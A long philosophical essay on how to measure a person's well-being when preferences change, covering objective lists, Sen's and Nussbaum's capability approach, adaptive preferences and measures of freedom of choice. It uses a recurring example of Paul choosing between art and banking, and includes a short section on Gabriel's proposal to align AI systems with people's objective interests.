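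To decide whether friendship belongs on the list, Fletcher asks us to imagine two people whose lives contain the same goods, except that one has more friendship. If their lives seem to go equally well, we have some evidence that friendship doesn't belong on the list. We should also check that a new item doesn't duplicate an old one. Fletcher suggests that knowledge might fail this check, because it seems good for people when they achieve an intellectual goal or exercise an intellectual virtue, and his list already covers both. If so, a false belief does not harm Bob just by being false. To say that conspiracy theories are bad for him, a list theorist would have to show that he was trying to find the truth, or that he now reasons badly.

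### Two grounds for a list

A philosopher might list friendship as a good because it benefits people whatever anyone thinks about it. Parfit describes objective list theories this way, as appealing directly to facts about value. Rice argues that people's considered judgements support the theory, but only as evidence. On his view, friendship would still benefit people if everyone came to think it worthless.

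A government might instead put friendship on a list because people with very different values can all accept that it generally matters. Officials can use such a list to compare competing claims without deciding whose values are correct. Scanlon observed in *Preference and urgency* (1975) that ranking claims only by people's preferences gives results that most of us would reject. For example, a collector might want a rare stamp more intensely than a patient wants medicine, but few people would think the collector's claim more urgent. Scanlon concluded that we seem to use objective standards for such comparisons, though he found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

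Scanlon's 1996 lecture offers a further argument for a shared list. Success in a person's main aims is a large part of her well-being, but a government choosing rules for everyone doesn't know what each person's aims will be. It could adopt rules that refer to people's well-being in the abstract and leave the details to be filled in case by case. Or it could look for particular kinds of opportunity, help and restraint that everyone has reason to want. Rawls's primary social goods, which include income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, are a list of the second kind. Scanlon regards the choice between these approaches as a moral one that no theory of well-being can settle.

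A public list may leave out a great deal. Scanlon points out that two people could have equal shares of Rawls's goods even if one was much happier and more successful. That may be acceptable for a government, which is responsible for only some parts of its citizens' lives, but it would be odd for a parent to care so little about the rest.

The two grounds also protect a good differently when preferences change. If everyone in a society came to despise leisure over several generations, officials could no longer defend it as a good that people of all outlooks accept. A philosopher who thinks leisure is good regardless of anyone's opinion would keep it on her list. Scanlon's test falls between these positions, because people can have reason to want something even if they don't want it.

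### Voorhoeve's shared list

Voorhoeve responds to Paul's dilemma with a shared list of goods. Some items are broad categories that people fill in differently: developing one's capacities, living the life one wants with family and friends, finding satisfaction in one's work and succeeding in one's main endeavours. Others are more specific, such as health, leisure and wealth.

He designs the list to cover both the different views people in a population hold and the successive views one person holds over a lifetime. Paul's counterpart, Rob, is a committed banker who would not want an artist's tastes even if he could have them. A public standard has to compare Paul's welfare with Rob's without assuming that either is right about the good life. The same standard can compare Paul the artist with the banker he might become, because they disagree in much the same way as Paul and Rob. If the artist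 and the banker can both recognise health and success as important, an adviser has some common ground for judging the two lives.

Voorhoeve adds to the list the goods and conditions that generally enable people to keep or develop the values they want to have. The list can then give weight to Paul's interest in remaining someone who loves art, an interest the moving standard left out.

The standard objection is that a single list with a single set of weights cannot fully respect each person's view of her own welfare. A monk who has renounced wealth counts as worse off for his poverty, whatever he thinks. Voorhoeve replies that this objection supports preference satisfaction only if preference satisfaction does fully respect those views, and Paul's case shows that it can't. A shared list may therefore respect each person's view of her own good as far as any public standard can.

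This reply is much stronger for Paul than for the monk. If the monk never changes his mind, a standard based on his preferences respects his view throughout his life, and the list does not. One could use preferences for people whose values are stable and a list for everyone else, but an adviser often can't tell in advance whose values will change. The reply also shows only that both standards sometimes override people. To show that a list does so less often or less seriously, one would have to look at a range of cases.

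### Scoring Paul's two careers

To aim at the goods on a list, an agent needs to turn them into a single quantity. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

V = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here each g is a life's score between 0 and 1 for one good, and each w is that good's weight. The weights add up to 1. Voorhoeve gives no such formula, and the scores below are invented as an illustration. The example has four goods, each with a weight of a quarter.

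| Good | Paul as a struggling artist | Paul as a successful banker |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Relationships | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Income | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Achievement | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **0.50** | **0.725** |

Paul's preferences do not appear in the formula, so his adviser will get the same totals before Paul goes to business school and after he graduates. The target passes the stability test, although different weights could put the artist's life first. Contentment as such does not raise the score. If a drug made Paul delighted to be poor and unrecognised, he would get everything he wanted, but his life would still score 0.50.

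Young Paul may not see this list as an improvement, since his adviser is still telling him to give up art. The moving standard favoured business school because bankers are easier to satisfy, and this list favours it because he would earn and achieve more.

Voorhoeve's additional item protects Paul's particular values, so it makes the ranking change when his values do. Suppose the adviser adds a score for how well each career enables Paul to keep the values he wants to keep, and gives it twice the weight of any other item. Art school gets 0.9 and business school 0.1, and the artist's life now leads by about 0.63 to 0.52. But once Paul has become a banker, he wants to keep a banker's values. If the adviser swaps the two scores, the banker's life leads by about 0.78 to 0.37.

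She could avoid this by scoring only resources that help people with any values, such as free time, education and the freedom to choose one's friends. Voorhoeve's wording supports this reading, since he refers to goods that generally enable people to keep or develop their values. The ranking would then be stable again. But a rich banker may have as many of these resources as an artist, so the item would not specially protect Paul's love of art.

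Achievement raises a related difficulty. If the adviser measures it by Paul's progress toward his own aims, Paul can improve his score by choosing easier aims. Scanlon thinks that the chance of success is at most a weak reason to adopt an aim. He cites Tolstoy's Ivan Ilych, who is distressed at the end of his life because the things he devoted it to now seem unimportant, not because he accomplished too little. If the adviser instead measures achievement by the worth of what Paul does, she has to compare a good painting with a profitable merger, and the artist and the banker would disagree about that as well.

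Even a correct score would not settle what the adviser should do. Scanlon considers someone who needs help from friends or family to become an artist or a labour organiser. This person has good reason to choose the career, although it will probably make his life go less well overall. Scanlon thinks his friends or family may have reason to help, depending on their relationship to him. A person who campaigns to save Venice cares about the city, not about how saving it would affect his own well-being, and young Paul may care about painting in the same way. Paul's adviser could accept that banking would be better for him and still lend him the rent for a studio.

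### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose a recluse scores 0.8 for relationships because his relatives visit every day, but he dreads their visits. It is hard to believe that the visits make his life go better. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Fletcher quotes, called any such theory "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good", because he thought that what is good for a person must be able to engage him. This is the main objection to objective lists, and Fletcher thinks it explains much of the appeal of desire theories.

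Fletcher answers it by choosing goods that already involve a positive attitude. Friendship requires affection, and achievement requires trying to do something. A relationship the recluse dreads therefore doesn't count as friendship. A person's attitudes matter because they help determine whether he has the good, but he doesn't also have to want friendship for it to benefit him.

Fletcher's list still allows some alienation. He describes an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he thinks it will corrupt his soul. Hedonists must say that any pleasure the ascetic feels still benefits him. Fletcher's list also includes pleasure, so it has the same implication unless pleasure benefits people only under certain conditions, a question he leaves open. His answer is also less useful to a government than to a philosopher. People can have good health or a high income without caring about either, and neither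 is on his list. A government that adopted the list would have to treat both as means to the goods on it.

Fletcher's answer also doesn't help Paul at the moment of choice. Once Paul had a banker's values, he would enjoy banking and work hard at it, so his achievements there would engage him. But those achievements don't interest him now. Fletcher's list ensures that people care about the goods in the lives they are leading, but they may have been indifferent or hostile to those goods beforehand.

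Another answer is to combine the two theories and count a listed good only if the person endorses it. Parfit discusses a hybrid of this kind at the end of his essay. It handles both awkward cases above. Counting grass does not benefit the man who loves it, because it is not on the list, and the visits do not benefit the recluse, because he doesn't want them. The hybrid keeps much of the appeal of each theory, but it has to specify when the endorsement counts.

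Suppose Paul endorses health and relationships throughout. As an artist he also endorses achievement in art but cares nothing for income or achievement in finance. As a banker he endorses income and achievement in finance and thinks achievement in art is worthless. If a good scores zero when he does not endorse it, the same invented figures give the following totals.

| Whose endorsement counts | Artist's life | Banker's life |
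|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (the plain list) | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Paul's in the life being judged | 0.45 | 0.725 |
| Paul the artist's, for both lives | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| Paul the banker's, for both lives | 0.40 | 0.725 |

Paul would most endorse art as an artist and banking as a banker. Judging each life by the endorsements he would have while living it implies that he should go to business school, despite his present objections. Adding a list of goods therefore still leaves the choice between frozen and moving standards, which bears out Bykvist's remark that hybrid theories inherit the problem he raises.

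The hybrid still has an advantage over plain preference satisfaction, because approving of a worthless thing doesn't make it count. An adviser who used the hybrid would gain nothing by giving Paul a craving for daily injections, but she could raise his score as an artist from 0.45 to 0.50 by teaching him to care about money.

One could require endorsement for some goods and not for others. Fletcher was partly inspired by David Sobel's suggestion that a person's attitudes are sometimes relevant to her good and sometimes not. Relief from pain seems to benefit a depressed patient who has stopped caring what happens to him, but it is much less plausible that an opera subscription benefits someone who hates opera. This seems to be the most promising form of the theory. But careers are more like opera than pain relief. Health would be good for Paul whatever he preferred, while what is good for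 him to do with his life would depend on his preferences, and his two selves disagree about that.

### Objective interests as an aim for AI

Researchers considered aiming AI systems at objective goods some years before the work on changeable preferences described above. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compared six possible aims for a system acting for one person: her instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. By her interests he meant what is objectively best for her, and he mentioned health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth.

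Gabriel saw several advantages in this aim. Informed preferences can be self-destructive, but a system that served a person's interests would not help her harm herself. It would also be less likely to harm other people if it considered their interests too. Philosophers disagree about well-being, but he thought most people accept some core elements of it, so the disagreement is narrower than the one about which goals are rational.

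Gabriel nevertheless found the aim incomplete. Theft may be in someone's interest, and punishing an innocent person may be in the interest of a society that wants to prevent a riot, but an AI system should do neither. A list theorist can reply that both acts damage the victim's interests, so the mistake is to serve one party or maximise a total, not to count objective goods. That is a fair reply, but a designer still needs principles for weighing one person's interests against another's, which is part of what Gabriel was asking for. He also asked whether future people and animals count, and whether the natural world has value apart from anyone's interests. He concluded that designers should align AI systems with moral principles, and that the main task was to find a fair way of choosing those principles.

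Later proposals have mostly followed him in seeking agreement on standards rather than a complete account of the good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, for example, proposes negotiated standards for assistants. None of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared is a list of goods, although a designer could use such a list to choose the outlook for one of them, privileged reward.

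Gabriel kept a more modest role for objective interests. He suggested that AI systems should not harm them, as a rough limit on what people may build and use. This limit needs far less precision than a weighted sum because the designer only has to identify serious harms. An assistant that followed it would refuse to help Paul ruin his health for his painting. It would have no grounds for choosing his career, since he can lead a decent life as an artist or a banker.

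## Capabilities: what people are able to do and be

An adviser who leaves the choice of career to Paul can still affect whether he has a real choice. An art school may admit him but charge fees he can't pay, and a business degree is of little use if no bank will hire him. Capability theorists take people's real opportunities as their target. The economist Amartya Sen pioneered the approach. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on a list of ten central capabilities, although Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list.

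### How resources become opportunities

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) compared two people with equal resources, one of whom has a disability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the disabled person is worse off because she can go only where a wheelchair can go, and after paying for the wheelchair she has less money for everything else. If she is easily pleased and the other person is not, equalising their pleasure would make matters worse by directing more resources to the able-bodied person. Sen argued that measuring either resources or pleasure overlooks what people are able to do and be.

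The encyclopedia's example of a bicycle shows how a resource becomes an opportunity:

1. A woman owns a bicycle, which is a resource. She values it because it can take her places.
2. Conversion factors determine how much mobility she can get from it. Some are personal, such as whether she has learned to ride. Others are social, such as whether her neighbours accept women on bicycles, or environmental, such as the state of the roads.
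3. If these factors are favourable, she has the capability to get around by bicycle.
4. She decides whether to use it. If she rides to work, she has the functioning as well.

An agent that aims at capabilities might therefore do more for her by paying for lessons or a cycle path than by buying her a better bicycle.

Leßmann, drawing on Sen, describes the process in terms of two sets. Let X be the person's budget set, which contains every bundle of goods she could obtain. Let F be her set of conversion functions, each of which represents a way she is able to use goods. Her capability set is then:

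Q = { f(x) : x ∈ X, f ∈ F }

Each member of Q is a combination of functionings that she could achieve. Combinations matter because a person may be able to do either of two things but not both. The encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who could take a job with long hours or stay at home to look after the children. If an agent checked these opportunities one at a time, it would count both as available and miss that the parent can't do both.

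Sen also counts the freedom to pursue goals that do not benefit the person, for example by giving up a promising career to campaign for global justice. He calls this agency freedom, and it gives Paul's adviser another reason to lend him the rent for a studio.

### Fasting and starving

Sen's best-known example compares a person who is fasting with a person who is starving. Both are undernourished, so they have the same functioning in this respect, but the fasting person could eat and the starving person has no food. An agent that aimed at nourishment itself would have the same reason to feed both, and it might have to override the fasting person's religious or political convictions. An agent that aimed at the capability to be nourished would provide food for the starving person and leave the fasting person alone.

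Sen and Nussbaum most often defend the focus on capabilities by saying that it leaves people free to choose among many ways of life. Others appeal to personal responsibility, because someone who turned down a good opportunity seems to have a weaker claim to help than someone who never had one.

The example is less effective against preference satisfaction. A preference theorist can tell the two people apart, because the person who is fasting is getting what she wants and the starving person is not. To show that preferences are the wrong target, capability theorists need an example of a starving person who has stopped wanting more food.

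### Learning to want less

The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to describe how people stop wanting things they can't have. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour and no longer wants them. Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster regarded this as an unconscious response to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. His account concerns only how the preference arises and does not require any view about what is good for the person who holds it.

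Sen was concerned with people whose deprivation has taught them to expect little. He observed that a person who is ill-fed, unsheltered and ill can still rank high in happiness or desire fulfilment if she has learned to take pleasure in small mercies. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has four, so 40% of her wants are satisfied. If she stops wanting the other six, the figure rises to 100% although her circumstances have not changed.

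Some of Sen's evidence came from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reports that widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness than widowers, but that only 2.5% of them described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers. A government that allocated medical care according to these answers would have given priority to the men.

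The figures show that self-reports can be a poor guide to need, but they don't by themselves establish that the widows' preferences had changed. A widow who called her health good might have been mistaken or comparing herself with other hungry women. The fox also has a false belief, since he thinks the grapes are sour. If adaptation always involved false beliefs, a preference theorist could correct them just as she corrects the thirsty man's belief about the glass of bleach.

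But a person can adapt without making a factual mistake. A widow may know that she is hungry, that others eat better and that more food would make her stronger, and yet no longer mind going without. More information will not necessarily restore a desire that she gave up because it was painful to keep. Her case is therefore more like Paul's than the thirsty man's, except that poverty and her low status in the family shaped her preferences, and Paul faced no such oppression.

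The same problem affects AI systems that learn from what people say and choose. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites Sen's argument as one reason preferences may be an unreliable guide for such systems.

### Which preferences are suspect

Not all adaptation is a problem. Nussbaum points out that most people who dreamed as children of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player adjust their hopes as they grow up, and that this is often good. We don't distrust their later career preferences, even if they never consciously decided on the change. She therefore rejects Elster's focus on how a preference arises and looks at what the preference is for.

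Nussbaum gives the example of videos that SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, made to make women more aware of their options. She asks us to imagine that the videos had instead taught women to stay hidden at home or to believe that they were made for physical abuse. We would not call that progress. In her view, we approve of the actual videos because we already hold that self-respect and economic agency are good. She counts a habitual preference for a central capability as evidence of what people should be entitled to, but not an equally habitual preference against it.

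Serene Khader combines the two approaches. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and if we don't think she would have formed it in better conditions. Khader also warns that outsiders can easily misapply the idea by mistaking a lack of options for a psychological problem, overlooking a trade-off the person is making, or failing to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

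Evidence is mixed on how common adaptation is. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that people's aspirations varied with their social background and experience. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to do so. But David Clark, writing about development studies, concluded that the evidence gives only limited support to the adaptation argument and is often hard to interpret. Burchardt's result also has more than one possible explanation, because a teenager from a poor family may leave school to earn money the family needs.

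### Interests and entitlements

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes two kinds of adaptive preference. A preference is well-being adaptive if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, usually because she formed it irrationally. She would be better off giving it up and getting what she then wanted. A preference is justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to, and this may be true even if the person who holds it is perfectly rational. Calling someone's preferences adaptive can sound like an insult to her rationality, but the paper argues that this worry confuses the two kinds.

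| Case | Poor guide to the person's interests? | Poor guide to entitlements? |
|---|---|---|
| A kidnap victim who has grown attached to the captor and does not want to leave | Yes | Yes |
| The fox who decides the grapes are sour | Yes | No, since he has no right to the grapes |
| A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat | No, given her situation | Yes |
| A well-informed person who wants enough to eat | No | No |

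If the widow's circumstances are unlikely to change, putting her children first may be her best option, because she cares about them and they may look after her later. But her willingness to go without food gives the government no reason to feed widowers first. When officials allocate food, they can disregard her preference without claiming to understand her life better than she does.

The distinction helps a government more than it helps a personal adviser. A trustee or an AI assistant acting for the widow has to decide what would be good for her, which depends only partly on what she is entitled to. Her entitlement is a reason to offer her food, but it does not settle what the assistant should do if she gives the food to her children.

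### Disabled people's preferences

Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum's test will dismiss the wrong preferences. Many physically disabled people are glad to live as they do. Barnes thinks capability theorists must regard a disabled life as lacking a central capability, such as bodily health, and so as worse than a similar life without the disability. If so, they must treat a preference for that life as adaptive and ignore it. Nussbaum's method then appears circular, because people with reliable preferences help draw up the list of central capabilities, but their preferences are reliable only if they already value what is on the list.

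Barnes instead trusts preferences that result from facts about who a person is, such as her sex or sexuality, and distrusts those that result from social wrongs, such as abuse. Since she regards disability as such a fact, she concludes that we should trust a disabled person's preference for her own life.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* answers Barnes by changing Nussbaum's test. For a person's view of the central capabilities to count, she must have had them, at least to a minimum level, but she does not have to value them. This explains why we would treat two people differently even though both prefer to live without comforts. One has joined a religious order after considering other ways of life, while the other is a woman in a patriarchal society who has never had an alternative.

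The paper then divides impairments into two groups. Deafness, blindness and restricted mobility deprive people of central capabilities mainly because societies make poor provision for them. A deaf child may get a bad education because her school concentrates on lip-reading and neglects everything else. With better schooling she could have all the central capabilities, and her preference for a deaf life would count like anyone else's. Chronic pain and severe paralysis, by contrast, remove a central capability whatever society does. If someone in constant pain said that freedom from pain was inessential to a flourishing life, that opinion might be accurate about the person's own life, but on the paper's view it would not remove freedom from pain from everyone's list.

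This reply deals with many of Barnes's cases, but it depends on a generous reading of the list. The paper holds that the capability to use one's senses does not require all five, because blind and deaf people have rich sensory lives. That is plausible, but a theorist who read the item more strictly would have to exclude them. The new test also requires a provisional list, since otherwise nobody could say which opportunities a person must have had. And it requires more experience from deaf people than from hearing people, because a deaf person's rejection of a central capability counts only if she has had it, while hearing people can help to write the list without knowing what a deaf life is like.

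### Before and after adapting

*Must adaptive preferences be prudentially bad for us?* argues that an adapted life can be better for the person someone has become and worse for the person she was, which complicates the claim that adaptation is bad for the person who adapts. Suppose Leila wanted to be a doctor at eighteen, but the universities in her country did not admit women. Thirty years later, she has built her life around her family and village and has no interest in medicine. Becoming a doctor now might well be worse for her than continuing her current life. But it would have been much better for her at eighteen to be able to study medicine and grow into someone who loved it.

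If this is right, the adviser has a strong reason to prevent Leila's adaptation but may have little reason to reverse it once it has happened. A capability target fits this advice fairly well, because opening the universities to women of all ages would help today's eighteen-year-olds, and Leila could decline to apply.

But her refusal would be hard to interpret. Robeyns notes that a person with adaptive preferences may have a capability and still believe that it is unavailable to her or that she ought not to use it. An agent that looks only at capabilities would record the open university as a success and treat her refusal as a free choice. The same problem can affect the list of capabilities that matter, since a community with low aspirations that helps choose them may leave out some it wrongly thinks are unattainable.

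For small projects, Robeyns proposes dealing with adaptive preferences through discussion. In Khader's version, a development worker who suspects that a preference is adaptive first asks how it affects the person's basic flourishing, then works with her on a plan for change. Ina Conradie worked in a similar way with women in a South African township. Discussion respects people more than overruling them does, but part of its success is a change in what they want. A theorist who aims at capabilities to avoid relying on preferences may still have to decide which changes in preference to encourage.

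### How to value a set of capabilities

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists define capabilities as opportunities for valuable things only, while others include bad and trivial ones. On the broader definition, a husband may have the capability to beat his wife, and a shopper may have the capability to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid. An agent that aimed only to increase people's opportunities would count both as achievements, so it also needs a way to judge which capability sets are better.

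We can value a set of options by the one the person chooses or by the best one in it. Both methods need a scale for rating the options, which can be a fixed judgement, such as that nourishment is good, or the person's current preferences. The table applies the four combinations to one person who is fasting and two who are starving. For simplicity, each set scores 1 or 0.

| How the set gets its value | Person who is fasting | Starving person who wants food | Starving person who has stopped wanting more |
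|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen option, fixed judgement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen option, current preferences | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best option, fixed judgement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best option, current preferences | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first method amounts to measuring functionings, and the second to measuring preference satisfaction. Only the third gives the result capability theorists want, that both starving people are badly off and the faster is not. It does so because somebody has judged nourishment to be good regardless of what the starving person now thinks. If the adapted person's own preferences determine which opportunity is best, her score is the same whether we measure opportunities or outcomes.

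Paul's case shows the same dependence. Suppose both careers are open to him and then the art school closes. His best option falls from 0.8 to 0.3 by the artist's ratings but stays at 1 by the banker's, so he has lost something only by the artist's ratings. An adviser who values capability sets by current preferences will therefore value the art school differently when Paul's preferences change, so her target fails the stability test.

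The adviser could instead value the set of options as a whole. A person who is fasting has every option that a starving person has and can also eat, so the adviser can say that the fasting person's set is larger without consulting anyone's preferences. Sen gives choice itself a role when he describes fasting as choosing not to eat when one could, which a starving person cannot do. On this approach, the closure of the art school is a loss to Paul whichever career he prefers. But the second brand of washing liquid is also a gain, unless the adviser has a further reason to say that it matters less than art school.

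For Sen, the capabilities that matter are those people have reason to value. The adapted widow has reason to value nourishment even if she doesn't care about it, much as Scanlon's woman has reason to learn French before she wants to. The target then doesn't depend on current preferences, but this leaves open who decides what people have reason to value. *The helicopter view* (2014), a blog post introducing the approach, asks whether the "people" in Sen's phrase are individuals or a group deciding together. If each person decides by reflection, the standard comes close to idealised preferences, and Paul's two selves may reach different conclusions. If a group decides, it may override both selves. Robeyns acknowledges that the capability approach sometimes reduces to a theory of desire fulfilment, and that adaptation is then a problem for it too.

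### Baber's preference-based reading

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks capabilities can be explained entirely in terms of preferences. *Worlds, Capabilities and Well-Being* (2010) reconstructs Sen's approach as a theory in which only satisfying preferences has value, but possible preferences count as well as actual ones. A situation can be good for a person because it satisfies her actual preferences or ones she could easily have had, which Baber calls nearby preferences. It can also be good because it is fruitful, meaning that it is compatible with a range of other situations that would satisfy more of her actual or nearby preferences.

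Baber's view gives preference theorists an answer to the problem of the contented widow. Going hungry satisfies the widow's actual preference, but it is unfruitful because a weak and often ill woman can do few of the other things she might easily have wanted, such as working for wages or travelling to see relatives. Good health would let her do far more of them. Baber can therefore say, without putting nourishment on an objective list of goods, that the widow would be better off well fed. On this view, capabilities matter because they allow a person to satisfy preferences that she doesn't have but easily might.

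Baber's theory may also be more stable than ordinary preference satisfaction. Suppose Paul is an artist who could easily have become a banker, and later becomes a banker who could easily have remained an artist. An adviser would count both the artist's and the banker's preferences before and after the change. Her ranking could still shift if actual preferences counted for more than nearby ones, or if some preferences became more remote as Paul settled into his career.

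A capability theorist can reply that Baber has the explanation backwards. The widow's hunger seems bad because of what it does to her, and it would still be bad if she were so set in her ways that she could not easily have had other preferences. Nussbaum's point about the SEWA videos suggests a second reply. In a violent society, a woman might easily have come to believe that she deserved to be beaten, but that gives nobody a reason to beat her. Baber could answer that being beaten is unfruitful, since injury and fear prevent a woman from doing most other things she might want.

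The two theories differ most where oppression is thorough. If no woman in a society has ever gone to school, a capability theorist who counts education as a central capability can say that they all lack something important. Baber has to show that these women could easily have wanted schooling, which is unclear, and which is harder to show the more completely the society has suppressed the desire. Hunger is an easier case for Baber, because almost anyone who stops wanting enough food could easily have gone on wanting it.

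## Keeping options open

Baber would protect the widow's health because it allows her to satisfy preferences she might easily have had. Economists came to a similar idea by thinking about long-range planning. In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), Koopmans tried to express formally why someone might want to be free to have different preferences later. He returned to the idea in the conference proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, suggesting that a planner might make a sacrifice now to "leave open more doors in the future". For example, a country might build factories that can make many kinds of goods, although specialised factories would be cheaper if the planner knew what people would want. Koopmans admitted that the idea was hard to formalise and that his own attempt had not gone far.

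### Choosing a menu before knowing one's tastes

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) formally models a person who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. If she values flexibility, she considers a menu at least as good as any shorter menu drawn from it. She may also prefer a menu of steak and salad both to steak alone and to salad alone. She would have no reason to if she knew which she was going to want, because one of the shorter menus would already contain it. Kreps showed that a person with such preferences chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

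The value of a menu x is then:

V(x) = Σₛ p(s) × max U(b, s), taking the maximum over the items b in x

Here s is a possible future taste, p(s) is its probability, and U(b, s) is the value of item b to someone with that taste. To value a menu, we find the value of the best item on it for each possible taste, then average these values, weighted by the probability of each taste. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, write the formula as an unweighted sum and note that this treats the tastes as equally likely.

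Suppose a diner is equally likely to want steak or salad. The dish she wants is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. Soup is an all-purpose good, worth 0.7 to her either way.

| Menu | Best item if she wants steak | Best item if she wants salad | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Soup | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Steak and soup | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Steak and salad | 1 | 1 | 1 |

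If she can have only one dish, she should take the soup unless she is more than 70% sure of her taste. The menu of steak and salad is better still if she can wait to order until she knows what she wants. If she has to order now, it gives her 0.5 on average, less than the soup. Keeping options open therefore helps a person only if she will learn something useful before she chooses.

Kreps's model still counts satisfied preferences, but it includes preferences a person may come to have. Someone must then decide how likely each taste is and how much satisfying it matters. A diner's own choices among menus are a reasonable guide to this, but Paul's are a worse one because he values a place at business school by an artist's standards. An adviser who valued Paul's menus as Paul does today would be applying the frozen standard.

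Choices among menus may also fail to reveal which tastes a person expects to have. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who always prefers the longer of two menus drawn from three items. She may expect to develop a favourite and be indifferent between the other two, or she may expect to have a clear first, second and third choice. Both explanations fit all her choices, so an observer cannot tell which is right. Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by adding lotteries to the menus, such as an even chance of receiving either of two items. One such lottery would be useless to her on the first explanation but valuable on the second.

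This method reveals only the tastes that she anticipates. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compare people's choices of menus with their later choices from those menus, and describe when a person has completely overlooked a taste she turns out to have. She would have put no value on keeping the relevant option open, so an agent that relied on her valuation might have closed it.

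### Measuring freedom of choice

It would be simpler to measure a person's options without predicting her tastes. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. If only the chosen option matters, Jill is equally well off in a society that allows her no other career and in one that offers many attractive careers. Most people would say she has more freedom in the second society.

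The simplest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derive it from three assumptions:

1. All menus with only one item offer the same freedom.
2. Two items offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

These assumptions imply that any two menus of the same length offer the same freedom. Steak alone offers the same freedom as soup alone, so adding salad to both makes steak and salad equal to soup and salad. Salad alone also offers the same freedom as bread alone, so adding soup to both makes soup and salad equal to soup and bread. Steak and salad therefore offer the same freedom as soup and bread. The same argument works for longer menus, and the second assumption ensures that a longer menu always offers more freedom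 than a shorter one.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this counting rule naive. It implies that opening an art school adds as much to a person's freedom as stocking another brand of washing liquid. An agent that tried to maximize the number of options could raise it by closing the art school and stocking two more brands.

Foster shows that the first assumption is mainly responsible. If we allow that an extra item may add nothing, the remaining assumptions let us only count items or treat all menus as equal. If we also weaken the third assumption, we can count up to some limit and ignore everything beyond it, but we still can't distinguish good options from bad ones. The first assumption rules that out because it implies that a person whose only option is prison has as much freedom as one whose only option is a holiday.

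One way to include quality is to value each menu by its best item according to the person's preferences. But this again implies that Jill gains nothing from the careers she rejects. Foster describes another approach that compares menus using every preference the person might have when they choose. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, according to each of those preferences, its best item is at least as good as the other menu's best item.

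The result depends heavily on which preferences we include. Suppose Paul could choose between two towns. The first has a business school and an art school with a red door. The second has three art schools, identical except that their doors are red, blue and green.

| Method | Town with more freedom |
|---|---|
| Count the schools | Second |
| Allow only an artist's preferences | Neither, since they are equal |
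| Allow an artist's and a banker's preferences | First |
| Allow every logically possible preference | No ranking |

The last row has no ranking because someone might care most about studying behind a green door. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each possible preference a probability, which allows a complete ranking and leads back to a formula like Kreps's. Foster notes that this can reduce to counting if every logically possible ordering is equally likely. Counting is therefore a reasonable measure for the few people who are as likely to care about the colour of a door as about their careers.

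Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, in a comment on work by Clemens Puppe, discuss a connection between ranking menus and combining the preferences of different people. A person's possible preferences are like voters who disagree about which menu is best, and an adviser has to decide which preferences to include before she can combine them. Robert Sugden, an economist and a leading defender of opportunity as a standard, once conceded that this decision requires "contestable ideas" about which preferences are normal or reasonable. An adviser who ignores a possible passion for green doors is making a judgement like Nussbaum's when she leaves something off her list of capabilities. AI researchers who use measures of empowerment to track how much people can achieve also have to decide which goals to include.

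### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Sugden's main argument for opportunity starts from evidence that many people have no settled preferences for an adviser to discover. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) reports that when people face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about a quarter of the time. He also describes an experiment in which experimenters asked participants to consider a sum taken from the first three digits of their social security number, then to name the payment they would require to listen to an unpleasant noise. Participants with numbers above the median demanded 60% more than the others.

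Sugden argues that satisfying unstable preferences can still matter to people. In his example, he goes into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and notices some cold, sweet drinks. He is thirsty and buys one, though he dislikes sweetness and might not have bought it if the shop had put the drinks on a lower shelf. Although his preference for the drink is unstable, he consistently wants to be able to buy what he wants when he wants it, and he would still endorse that wish after careful thought.

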